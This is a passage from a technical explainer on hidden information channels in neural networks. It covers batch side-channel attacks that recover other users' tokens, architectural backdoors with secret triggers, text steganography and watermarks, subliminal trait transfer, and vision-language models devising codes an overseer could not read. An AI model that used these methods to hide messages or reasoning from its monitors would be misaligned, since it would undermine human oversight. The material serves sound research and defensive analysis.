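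Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the code that people correct. To encourage this, he adds a loss that measures the model's errors after true values replace all its concept scores. The 500 extra units keep their values, so the model learns to take the concepts from the scores and everything else from those units. Correcting concepts then improved accuracy, and the model with extra units remained much more accurate than the independent one. Without the added loss, several leaky models gained almost nothing from corrections when the list of concepts was incomplete.

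He also compared the five largest weights that the two models used for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent models trained from different starting points, so the leaky model treats the most important concepts much as the independent one does. The extra units may still matter, because 500 small weights can add up to a large effect, and the gain of 26 percentage points still has to be explained.

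The experiments are a good argument for allowing this leakage when a designer wants an accurate model that experts can correct. Espinosa Zarlenga grants that users cannot fully reconstruct how such a model reaches its answers, but points out that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its answers from an incomplete list of concepts either. He also accepts that leakage may help a model learn misleading shortcuts, though he regards this as a general problem of neural networks. But if the designer wants to limit what the receiver learns, the extra units defeat the purpose, because 500 of them in float32 can hold up to 16,000 bits, while 22 yes-or-no concepts hold at most 22.

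### Codes meant to carry only an action

Latent action models have a similar problem with video. Robots could learn a great deal from ordinary videos, but these rarely record which actions produced the movements, so a latent action model is meant to infer the actions. The sender takes the current frame and the next one and produces a small code. The receiver predicts the next frame from only the current frame and the code. The designers hope the code will represent the action, so that it can replace the missing action label when they train a robot.

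But the next frame also contains changes that the action did not cause, such as a person walking past or a movement of the camera. The receiver cannot predict these from the current frame, so the loss rewards the sender for including them in the code. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove that this happens in a simplified model in which both parts are linear. The receiver computes its prediction as

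A × (current frame) + B × (code)

where A and B are learned matrices. Suppose training has found the best possible solution and the code contains nothing about the new background. The prediction then misses the background's contribution to the changes that B can produce. A sender that transmitted the full change in those directions, from action and background together, would achieve a lower loss with the same receiver. The supposed best solution was therefore not the best. The proof assumes that the background varies in every direction.

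Sending the action is sometimes less useful than sending other information. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues used a small grid in which a square moved along a fixed path while the four pixels of the bottom row changed at random. The receiver could work out the square's next move from the current frame, but it could learn about the random pixels only from the code. As these pixels became brighter, the code carried more information about them, even though the codebook had only five entries.

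Lee and colleagues tested a model on pairs of real video clips that showed different robots making the same movement. They gave the sender the current frame from the first robot's clip and the next frame from the second's. If the code held only the action, the receiver would have drawn the first robot after the movement. Instead, it drew something closer to the second robot. The match to the first robot's next frame was 7.3 dB lower than in normal operation, meaning the squared error was more than five times as large. The match to the second robot's next frame was only 1.9 dB below what the model achieved when both frames came from that robot's clip. The code evidently carried the next frame's appearance as well as the movement.

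### Shrinking the code without losing information

A designer might try to suppress the background detail by penalising the variance it causes in the code. Lee and colleagues point out that this variance has no meaning by itself. If the sender divides its code by 1,000 and the receiver multiplies B by 1,000, then

(1,000 B) × (code / 1,000) = B × code

The predictions and the mutual information stay the same, but the variance of the code falls by a factor of a million. This also holds in floating-point storage, since dividing a number by a power of two normally changes only its exponent and keeps its fraction bits.

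Lee and colleagues therefore measure the variance relative to the size of the code, which rescaling does not affect. They also show that a penalty on large weights makes the raw variance meaningful again, because the receiver can no longer increase B without increasing the penalty. This lets them calculate a minimum background variance the code must contain. The weight penalty does not remove the background detail. Noise of a fixed size, as in the minimal concept bottleneck model, would penalize shrinking the code.

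### Making background detail less useful

Lee and colleagues also tested three changes that make background detail less useful to send. The first also trains the code to predict known actions. The second computes the code from a clip of the same movement with a different robot or background, so only what the two clips share helps the receiver. The third replaces raw pixels with the output of DINOv2, an existing image network that responds more to objects than to their surroundings.

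They repeated the robot swap with each version. In the middle column, a positive number means the prediction was closer to the swapped frame, and a negative number means it was closer to the correct one. The last column gives a linear probe's error in estimating the robot arm's movement from the code. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

| Training | Closeness to the swapped frame | Error in arm movement |
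|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.7 dB | 0.42 |
| Known actions | −4.0 dB | 0.12 |
| Code from a matching clip | −3.2 dB | 0.36 |
| DINOv2 | −3.4 dB | 0.32 |

All three changes reversed the result of the swap. Known actions also gave by far the lowest movement error, though partly because the training target was close to what the probe measured. The other two changes barely improved on the standard method's error by comparison, so a code can leak much less background and still describe the action poorly.

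## Routes around the bottleneck

The background detail in a latent action model travels inside the code. Information can also bypass the code and reach the receiver through parts of the system that nobody thought of as channels, such as a rescaling step, a routing rule or the border of an image. The data processing inequality does not limit what these routes carry, because it applies only when everything passes through the code.

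### One large value that sets the strength of the rest

StyleGAN, an NVIDIA image generator, builds pictures from feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each represent one kind of detail. It uses instance normalization to shift and rescale each map to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This should erase the maps' relative strengths, since multiplying every value in a map by ten doesn't change the result.

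In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) investigated a blob like a water droplet that appeared in most of the generator's images. Even when the blob was hard to see in the final image, it was present in all the feature maps from a resolution of about 64 by 64 upwards. They hypothesized that the blob carries signal strength past the normalization. Suppose the ordinary values in a 64 by 64 map have a standard deviation of 1, and the network adds a single spike of 640. The spike adds 640²/4,096 = 100 to the variance, so normalization divides the whole map by about 10. By changing the spike's height, the network can make the rest of the map arbitrarily weak.

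The droplets disappeared when Karras and colleagues removed the normalization. With the normalization in place, perhaps one image in a thousand lacked the droplet, and those images were severely corrupted, so later layers apparently depended on it. Neither observation measures how much information the spike carried.

The repair divides each layer's weights by the expected standard deviation of its output, instead of dividing the output by its actual standard deviation, so a spike can't change the divisor. The droplets disappeared, and the standard measure of image quality barely changed. But the repair gives up the original restriction, because differences in actual strength can now pass through without a spike.

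Language models do something similar. Their normalization divides every number in a vector by a measure of the vector's overall size, so one huge number shrinks the others. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters whose largest activations reached about 6,000. Capping activations at 100 made training fail. When they added learned gates that could rescale the signal directly, the peak fell to 430 and the loss improved slightly, from 1.964 to 1.951.

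A network may still perform a spike's function after the spike disappears. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), changes to the normalization suppressed the spikes in a language model, but the model still gave the first token an outsized share of attention. Researchers had linked this attention pattern to the spikes, but the model now produced it another way.

### Batches that connect separate inputs

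He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained an image network, MoCo, without labels. Two encoders each process a different random crop of the same photograph. The first encoder's output has to match the second's more closely than it matches stored outputs from other photographs. If each output depends only on its own crop, the encoders can succeed only by recognising what the two crops have in common.

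Both encoders used batch normalization, which rescales values by the mean and variance of all the images a processor handles together. Eight processors each handled 32 photographs from a batch of 256, and the two crops of a photograph were processed with crops of the same 31 other photographs. Their outputs could therefore share a trace of the same statistics. The stored outputs came from earlier batches with different statistics, so this trace was enough to identify the right match.

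Without a fix, accuracy on the matching task quickly passed 99.9%, while accuracy on a separate image classification test soon fell. To prevent this, He and colleagues shuffled the order of the images before the second encoder divided them among processors, so that the two crops had different neighbours. This stopped the shortcut without changing the images or the task, which is good evidence for their explanation. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists other remedies, including layer normalization, which uses values from only one input, and computing the statistics across all processors.

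In systems that serve many users, a similar connection can expose private data. Servers process several users' requests in one batch to save time, and should keep the requests separate. Many also round activations to 8 bits, using a step size that depends on the values present:

step = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

If the software computes one step size for the whole batch, each user's numbers affect how the others' are rounded. With values from −1 to 1, the step is about 0.008. If another user's request contains a 9, the step grows to 0.039.

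*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) turned this into an attack. The attacker shares a batch with the victim, records the probabilities in its own output, and tests which candidate token in the victim's place would reproduce them. In batches of two, the attack recovered 99.6% to 100% of the victim's tokens. It would be harder on a real server, where batches are larger and hardware varies. At least four popular software frameworks allowed the vulnerable setting, and it was a default in three of them. Computing a separate step size for each token closes the route completely and can be faster.

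### Routing that depends on later words

A mixture-of-experts language model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. During training the model receives whole texts, but it should predict each token only from the earlier ones. Under "expert choice" routing, each expert picks the tokens with the highest scores from a stretch of text, so that all experts process the same number of tokens. Whether an expert picks a token then depends on the scores of later tokens, so the model can get some information about later tokens from which experts processed the current one.

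Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, estimated how much this could reveal. Suppose a layer has N experts, a stretch has T tokens, and each token goes to K experts on average. Each expert then picks m = KT/N tokens. The number of ways to do this is greater than ((T − m)/m)^m. If R = K/N, the fraction (T − m)/m equals (1 − R)/R. Taking the logarithm, multiplying by N experts and dividing by T tokens gives

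bits per token > K log₂((1 − R)/R)

With 16 experts and an average of 2 per token, R is 1/8 and the formula gives 2 × log₂ 7 = 5.6 bits per layer. Nine such layers give about 50 bits, while identifying the next token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15.

The 50 bits are a lower estimate of how much information the routing patterns could carry, not a measurement of how much leaks. An exact count for long stretches gives N times the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability R, or about 78 bits over nine layers. Much of that capacity carries information the model may legitimately use, because the patterns also depend on the current token and earlier ones.

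To test whether models learn to use this route during training, Wang and colleagues shortened the stretch from 8,192 tokens to 512, which gives each later token more influence over the selection. The loss fell abnormally, by about 10%. Most of that improvement disappeared when they mixed tokens from different places before the selection, so that a token no longer competed with the tokens that followed it. A model that has learned this shortcut can't use it when writing new text, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

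Their repair lets each token choose its experts but adds an adjustment to every expert's score. After each batch, the adjustment goes down for overused experts and up for underused ones, so it contains information only from past batches. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps more of the original idea by letting each expert accept any token whose score exceeds a running threshold, also computed from earlier batches. Its largest model, which used expert choice for the first 4,000 training steps while the thresholds settled, had a loss 0.067 lower than a model in which tokens chose their experts. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026), which routes tokens through a model's layers in a variable order, states the general rule that a router may use only information that will also be available during generation.

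### Borders that mark position

A convolutional network slides the same small filters over every part of an image, which by itself gives a filter no information about where in the image it is. But most such networks surround the image with zeros to keep the output the same size as the input, and these zeros change a filter's output near the border. On an all-white image, with white equal to 1, a filter that averages a 3 by 3 square gives 1 in the interior, 0.67 along an edge and 0.44 in a corner. Each further layer can carry this difference at least one step inwards.

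Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether the trained classifier VGG16 retains position information. They froze the classifier and trained a single small layer to produce a smooth left-to-right gradient from its features, whatever the image showed. The table gives the rank correlation between the layer's output and the true gradient on photographs.

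| What the small layer reads | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The image itself | 0.01 |
| The image itself, with a border of zeros | 0.27 |
| VGG16 features, zeros removed | 0.38 |
| VGG16 features, normal | 0.74 |

The normal network's features gave 0.87 even on plain white images, which contain no visible clue to position. The third row is less clear, because the classifier was trained with the zeros in place and removing them may have damaged other features too. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concludes that networks without padding cannot encode position.

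Removing the zero padding can stop a network from leaking position information, but it can also hurt performance. When Islam, Jia and Bruce trained VGG16 to label each pixel by object type, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 23.1% with zero padding and 12.3% without it. Designers therefore have to decide whether the task needs position information before treating it as a leak.

### Skip connections

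Some bypasses are in plain view. Most modern networks add a layer's input back to its output, as in the update that Qiu and colleagues give for language models:

next state = state + F(state)

If a designer puts the bottleneck inside F in a residual layer x + F(x), the addition carries the full state x past it. Suppose F reduces the state to four numbers with 16 levels each, a code of 16 bits. If the state consists of 4,096 float32 numbers, the next layer still receives up to 131,072 bits. This follows from the architecture, but the addition is so common that a diagram may leave it out. The designer can fix this by removing the addition at the bottleneck. Older concept models with a direct path from input to answer would need that path removed too.

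### Length and silence

A designer who checks every symbol in a message may forget to count the symbols. A message of 0 to 255 symbols has 256 possible lengths, so its length alone can carry

log₂ 256 = 8 bits

even if all the symbols are identical. These 8 bits don't simply add to the maximum for the symbols. With binary symbols there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁵⁵ = 2²⁵⁶ − 1 possible messages, or just under 256 bits, compared with 255 bits if every message has 255 symbols. Variable length matters most when something else restricts the content, such as encryption or a filter.

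*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper can infer information from a chatbot's encrypted reply. Encryption hides the text, but many services send the reply a few tokens at a time, which exposes the size and timing of each piece. In simulations, sending at least five tokens together removed most of the risk for the models tested, though some real services that sent groups of about that size were still moderately vulnerable. Padding every message to 255 symbols would remove the length signal, and padding each message to one of four permitted lengths would reduce the signal to 2 bits.

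A sender can also signal by staying silent. Even if its only possible message is an alarm, it can transmit the whole 20-digit number from the toy case by either triggering the alarm or staying silent in each of 20 rounds. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) credits the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with emphasising that silence can carry information when processes share a clock. Without agreed times, the receiver can't tell silence from a message that is still on its way. *Silence* (2018) adds that a missing message becomes ambiguous if the sender may have crashed. That makes the signal less reliable but doesn't eliminate it. To close the route, the sender has to transmit in every round, with a dummy message when it has nothing to report.

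### Tracing every dependency

A designer can look for such routes by working backwards from the receiver:

1. Define the source exactly, for example one user's request or all words after the current one.
2. List everything the receiver can observe, including stored state, random seeds, and the number, order and timing of messages.
3. For each item, list whatever influenced it, including values that only set a scale, decide a ranking or choose which computation runs.
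4. Repeat this until every path ends at the source, the code or a fixed constant. Treat an average, maximum or ranking as depending on every value that enters it.
5. Remove or count every path that reaches the source without crossing the code.

A tester can then check the result experimentally by holding the code and any random seeds fixed, changing the source, and comparing the receiver's outputs digit by digit. For expert choice, this means changing the last word of a text and checking whether the outputs for earlier words change. Checking gradients instead would make the route look closed, because a ranking has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

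In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) automated the tracing for batches. Their checker analyses a model's graph (its operations and their connections) and tries to prove that no user's input can affect another user's output. More than 200 models on the sharing site Hugging Face failed the check because they computed a shared step size for rounding. A proof also covers rare inputs that an experiment would miss. Küchler and colleagues built models that copied data between users only when a request contained a secret trigger, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to include.

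Such a proof covers only what is in the graph. Küchler and colleagues assume that the sizes of inputs and outputs reveal nothing secret, that other software handles stored state safely, and that the compiler translates the graph faithfully. They do not cover timing. The graph also omits the rounding differences that depend on how many requests share a batch, which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes as the largest source of run-to-run variation. One user's output can therefore reveal something about how busy the server is, much like the slowdown in Lampson's example, even though the graph does not connect users to each other.

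Tracing also depends on what counts as the source. The zeros around an image are constants, so a search for paths from the image's content would miss them, even if the designer wanted to hide position. Tracing can't detect misuse of a permitted path either. StyleGAN's spike went through the normalization step like every other value, so a map of the connections would not have revealed the problem.

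## Hidden information in text and formatting

Closing every bypass does not remove the hidden codes in the message. In the toy case, sixteen choices between equivalent wordings carried sixteen extra digits, and longer texts contain many more such choices.

### Thirty free choices

Suppose a reply contains 30 places where either of two forms would do: "about" or "around", "do not" or "don't", a comma before "and" or none, a hyphen or an asterisk in front of a list item, one space after a full stop or two. The reply then has

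2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

versions with the same meaning, so the choice among them can carry 30 bits. That is enough for the 20-digit number in the toy case, with ten bits to spare. Order can add more. A list of ten ingredients has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, worth another 21.8 bits.

The count is right only if the choices are independent. If mixing British and American spellings would look like a mistake, twelve words that differ between the two offer one choice rather than twelve.

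Any ordinary letter is full of free choices in wording and formatting, but they carry hidden information only if the sender and receiver share a convention about what each choice stands for. Something in their training or task also has to reward using that convention.

### Cachin's criterion

Hiding information in a free choice can leave evidence. Suppose a writer normally uses "about" nine times out of ten and "around" otherwise. To hide a full bit in each choice, a sender has to use both words equally often, and an inspector who counts words could notice the change.

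The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a precise criterion for avoiding this in 1998, which *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) applies to text from language models. Let P be the probability distribution of ordinary texts and Q the distribution of texts with hidden messages. The hiding scheme is perfectly secure if

D(P ‖ Q) = 0

where D is the KL divergence. This requires P and Q to be identical, so no test of the text can do better than guessing. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* also describes a weaker version, in which the divergence only has to stay below a small number ε.

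In the example, the divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits per choice, or 16 bits over 30 such choices. An ordinary text would typically be about 60,000 times more probable under P than under Q, so an inspector who knew both distributions could easily tell which one a text came from. To avoid detection, a sender has to keep the nine-to-one ratio. Each choice then carries at most its entropy, 0.47 bits, and 30 choices carry at most 14 bits instead of 30.

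The same limit applies to whole texts. For a hidden message M, a text S and a key K that sender and receiver share,

I(M; S | K) ≤ H(S | K) ≤ H(S)

If hiding the message leaves the distribution of texts unchanged, H(S) is the entropy of ordinary text. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) derives that this entropy is the capacity under Cachin's criterion. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a method that approaches this capacity for sources in which each letter depends on a limited number of earlier letters.

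A sender can reach the limit by running a compression code backwards. Shannon's four-letter source used the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 for A, B, C and D. The sender splits the hidden digits into these codewords and writes the corresponding letters. The toy number begins 10 110 0 10 111, which becomes BCABD. If the digits look random, as encrypted digits do, A appears half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each, as in ordinary output. The receiver turns the letters back into codewords and recovers the digits, at an average of 1.75 bits per letter.

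A language model also assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a similar method can hide information in its text. The entropy of the model's output limits how much the text can hide, so a token the model is certain of carries no hidden information.

### Watermarks in language-model text

Companies can use the same principle to mark text openly, for example with a code that identifies the model or user that produced it. The reader of such a watermark has a secret key but usually doesn't know the model's probabilities, which makes the message harder to recover.

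In *ArcMark*, Gilani, Long and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of this ignorance for a simple case. The model always has two equally likely next tokens, and any pair from a large vocabulary can come up. A receiver that knew the pair could read 1 bit from each choice. Without that knowledge, the capacity is

log₂(2/√e) ≈ 0.28 bits per token

Their method uses the key to place all tokens around a circle in random order. The message and the key select a target point, and the sender writes whichever of the two tokens is nearer to it. Each token still appears half the time, averaged over keys. Let u be the distance from the target to the written token, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. An unrelated token would be equally likely to lie at any distance, but the nearer of two random tokens has probability density 2(1 − u). The average of log₂(2(1 − u)) under this density is 1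 − 1/(2 ln 2), which is the 0.28 bits above.

In tests on two Llama models, Gilani and colleagues embedded 3, 8 or 16 bits in texts of up to 300 tokens. Sixteen bits in 300 tokens is about 0.05 bits per token. Llama2-7B's text had a perplexity of roughly 2.5 to 4.25, which corresponds to an entropy of 1.3 to 2.1 bits per token. A receiver with the same model and prompt could therefore, in principle, read about 400 to 630 bits from 300 tokens. Two parts of an AI system that share a model are closer to this case than a watermark reader is, so they may be able to exchange more than watermarks have carried. Requiring natural text still lowers the limit a great deal. The earlier figure of 8,300 bits for a natural language autoencoder's description assumed that any string of 500 tokens was allowed, while 500 tokens of ordinary-looking text carry about 1,000 bits at 2 bits per token.

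ArcMark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged only on average over keys. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *SIMPLEMARK* that if the probabilities must stay the same for every individual key and message, the capacity is zero, because each text is equally likely whatever the message. This does not contradict the entropy result, which only requires texts to match ordinary ones on average over messages and keys.

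The difference matters if an observer can repeat a question while the key stays the same. Kim and colleagues ran ten prompts 10,000 times each, with and without watermarks, and compared the next tokens. For ArcMark, the best possible detector could flag watermarked output 46 to 57 percentage points more often than unmarked output. Their own method caps this advantage at a chosen level for each token, such as 5 points. A lower cap leaves less capacity, so they also tested texts of 500 to 1,000 tokens for caps of 1 and 5 points. Hiding a message this way doesn't have to make the text worse. With a 3-bit message and a 5-point cap, a Qwen model solved 278 of 300 math problems, compared with 272 without a watermark.

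### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Text can also carry information that nobody meant to put there. In a 2026 *Nature* study of subliminal learning, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a "student" model picked up a trait by training on seemingly unrelated output from a "teacher" model.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers give the teacher an instruction saying that it loves a certain animal, such as cats. The teacher then continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any reply that contains anything else. The student trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples without seeing the instruction. Finally, the researchers ask the student in 50 different ways what its favorite animal is.

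Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan "subliminalmente" rasgos no deseados* reports that in the *Nature* study, a GPT-4.1 student whose teacher favored owls named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. Students of teachers with harmful tendencies encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model.

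A short calculation explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, for whatever inputs the student will train on. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change with the teacher's is

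η Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. If Δ was a gradient step that made the teacher more likely to name owls, then to a first approximation, a small enough step cannot make the student less likely to name them. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, it has a different J, and the dot product can be negative.

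The proof covers only one small step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the effect over a full training run. Their teacher network learned to recognize handwritten digits with ten of its outputs and had three extra outputs with no task. A student with the same starting weights learned to imitate only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The direction that improved imitation and the direction that improved digit recognition were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this slight overlap from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student imitated the extra outputs just as well.

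In many experiments with language models, the teacher's trait comes from an instruction, so its weights don't change. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along this vector removed more than half of the acquired preference. The vector also shifts which numbers the model chooses, and the shift depends on the particular model, which would explain why another model usually can't learn the trait from those numbers.

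### How much the models must share

A shared base model greatly helps subliminal learning but is not strictly required. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained many students from small Pythia language models and compared each with control students whose teachers had no preference. The table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, and the median increase in that animal's probability among those students.

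| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so these figures may not apply to normal practice.

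The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the text around the question. One student that had learned from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt used in its training, but only 13% of the time under an empty one, close to its original 9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, so they called it an artifact of that technique. But Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all the weights, which rules out the adapter as a general explanation.

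### A trace is different from a message

The numbers contain a statistical trace of the teacher's state, which is much more limited than a channel for arbitrary messages. To test how simple this trace can be, Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its replies with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers independently with those frequencies. Although the order of the new lists was random, they kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models. They kept only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, and earlier researchers had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models. Some models evidently respond mainly to the frequencies of the numbers, and others to patterns in their sequence.

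Training data can carry hidden information even when no teacher model generated it. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, gave a Llama model with 1 billion parameters lists of uniformly random numbers. They estimated how training on each number would affect the model's preference for elephants, then excluded the 27% of numbers estimated to reduce that preference most from the training loss. After training, the model named elephants 80% of the time, up from 17%. Excluding a random selection of numbers made little difference, so the information about elephants came from the researchers' selection. The numbers that worked best varied from model to model, which means the link between a number and an animal lies in the student's weights.

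The amount of information is also small. If the student's answers perfectly revealed which of 16 animals the teacher preferred, 10,000 training examples would have delivered 4 bits. Under an agreed code, a single three-digit number can carry almost 10 bits. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes the inefficiency partly to sampling noise, which averages out with more independent examples but not with repeated training on the same ones. A person who controls the teacher could still send a short message by choosing its trait.

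The numbers provide the free choices that a hidden message needs, and the similar weights of the teacher and student replace an agreed convention. The student's loss rewards it for learning the teacher's statistics, but nothing rewards the teacher for putting them in the numbers.

### Protocols that agents develop for a task

If a task rewards both sides for communicating, they can develop a convention from scratch. In 2016, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained agents on cooperative puzzles without assigning meanings to their messages in advance. In one puzzle, prisoners enter a room one at a time and can leave a single bit by setting a light switch. The agents learned to use this bit to work out when everyone had visited the room. One of the training methods was joint training, as discussed earlier, with gradients passing from the receiver back to the sender.

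Models that already know a language can invent a code without further training. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 that accept images and text. A sender described one of ten pictures, and a receiver had to pick it out, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for an efficient private vocabulary, the receiver identified pictures of flags with 89% accuracy from descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% for ordinary English of that length.

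They also asked for codes that an outsider would not understand. The receiver either got the sender's code or invented its own from the same pictures. An overseer read the message as ordinary language. The table shows accuracy on the flags, where guessing would give 10%.

| Sender → receiver | Sender's code | Own code | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| Pixtral → Pixtral | 80% | 62% | 22% |
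| Pixtral → GPT-4o | 63% | 29% | 34% |

GPT-4o's 71% is only weak evidence that copies of a model share a convention, because that receiver knew a code was in use and the overseer didn't. The Pixtral rows are better evidence. GPT-4o played this game better than Pixtral in plain English, but when neither GPT-4o nor a second copy of Pixtral had seen the sender's code, the second copy understood Pixtral's messages much better than GPT-4o did.

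These codes were hard to read but easy to spot. GPT-4o wrote messages such as "r2c2 k8c4", which would immediately fail Cachin's criterion. The instructions also asked for secrecy, so the results show that agents can create hidden text codes, but not whether they create them unprompted in everyday use.

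## Measuring how much a trained network sends

When a receiver picks out the right flag or picks up a teacher's favorite animal, the messages it gets must carry something useful, but that doesn't show how many bits they carry. Nobody can compute the number exactly for a large trained network. A tester can try to prove that at least a certain number of bits get through (a lower bound) or that no more than a certain number do (an upper bound), but some popular estimates are neither.

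### Lower bounds from a trained decoder

One way to get a lower bound is to train a new network to predict the input x from the code z. If q(x | z) is the probability that this decoder gives to the true input, then

I(X; Z) ≥ H(X) − average of log₂(1/q(x | z))

In the toy case, a perfect decoder gives the full 4 bits, while a badly trained one with an average surprise of 18 bits gives only 2. If the tester uses fresh data, a poor decoder can only make the result too low, apart from sampling error.

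The tester needs to know H(X), which is easy for random digits and very hard for photographs. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that a tester can still compare two codes for the same inputs, because the unknown H(X) cancels. A tester can also train a probe to predict one property whose entropy is known, such as whether a review is positive. The code holds at least as much information about the whole input as about any one property of it.

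If the decoder gives only its best guess, Fano's inequality converts its error rate into bits. The version used earlier for the dots on a roof was slightly simplified. In the exact form, which *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states, a guesser with M candidates and an error rate of ε leaves at most h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1) bits of uncertainty. The first term covers whether the guess is wrong, and the second covers which other candidate is right if it is. With equally likely candidates, this gives

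I(X; Z) ≥ log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

This also works for a receiver that outputs an image or a list of numbers. The tester takes the candidate nearest to the output as the receiver's guess. Scarlett and Cevher use this step to turn estimation problems into guessing problems.

### The ceiling on InfoNCE

Contrastive estimators train a network to tell matching pairs of inputs and codes from mismatched ones. The best known is InfoNCE. It takes K inputs with their codes, and a trained network gives every possible pair a positive score s. The estimate is

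I(X; Z) ≥ average of log₂ [ s(xᵢ, zᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ s(xⱼ, zᵢ)) ]

The matching pair's score is also one of the K terms in the sum, so the fraction can't exceed K and the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. With K = 1,000 candidates, the limit is 9.97 bits, and raising it by one bit requires doubling the number of candidates.

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, studied a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and an instruction into a robot's movements. Tai used InfoNCE to estimate how much information the model's image encoder still captures about a picture after an attacker has altered it slightly. With 128 candidates, the estimate was 4.6 nats, close to the ceiling of 4.85. It is still a valid lower bound, but the true value could be far higher. Poole and colleagues describe variants that have a higher ceiling but give results that vary more from sample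 to sample.

### Estimates that can be too high

Another popular estimator, MINE, has no such ceiling. It trains a network f to maximise

average of f over matching pairs − ln(average of e^f over mismatched pairs)

This is a lower bound in nats if the averages are exact, but a tester can only estimate them from samples. Suppose f is 20 on every matching pair, 20 on one mismatched pair in a million and 0 on the rest. The exact value is 20 − ln 486, or about 13.8 nats. A sample of 1,000 mismatched pairs will almost certainly include none where f is 20, and the estimate will then be 20 nats. Poole and colleagues conclude that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds.

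McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. They also proved that no other method can avoid the problem. Consider any procedure that reports a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. If N is at least 50, then at least 96% of the time the reported bound is no higher than

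2 ln N + 5 nats

That is about 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying 256 bits, the size of a common watermark, would take more than 10³⁷ samples.

A small sample can't distinguish a huge source from a moderately large one. Suppose 1,000 samples are all different. They may come from a source with trillions of possible values, but 1,000 draws from 50 million equally likely values would also contain no repeat about 99% of the time. The smaller source has an entropy of only 26 bits, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. A procedure that has to be right for both sources can't return much more than 26 bits for either.

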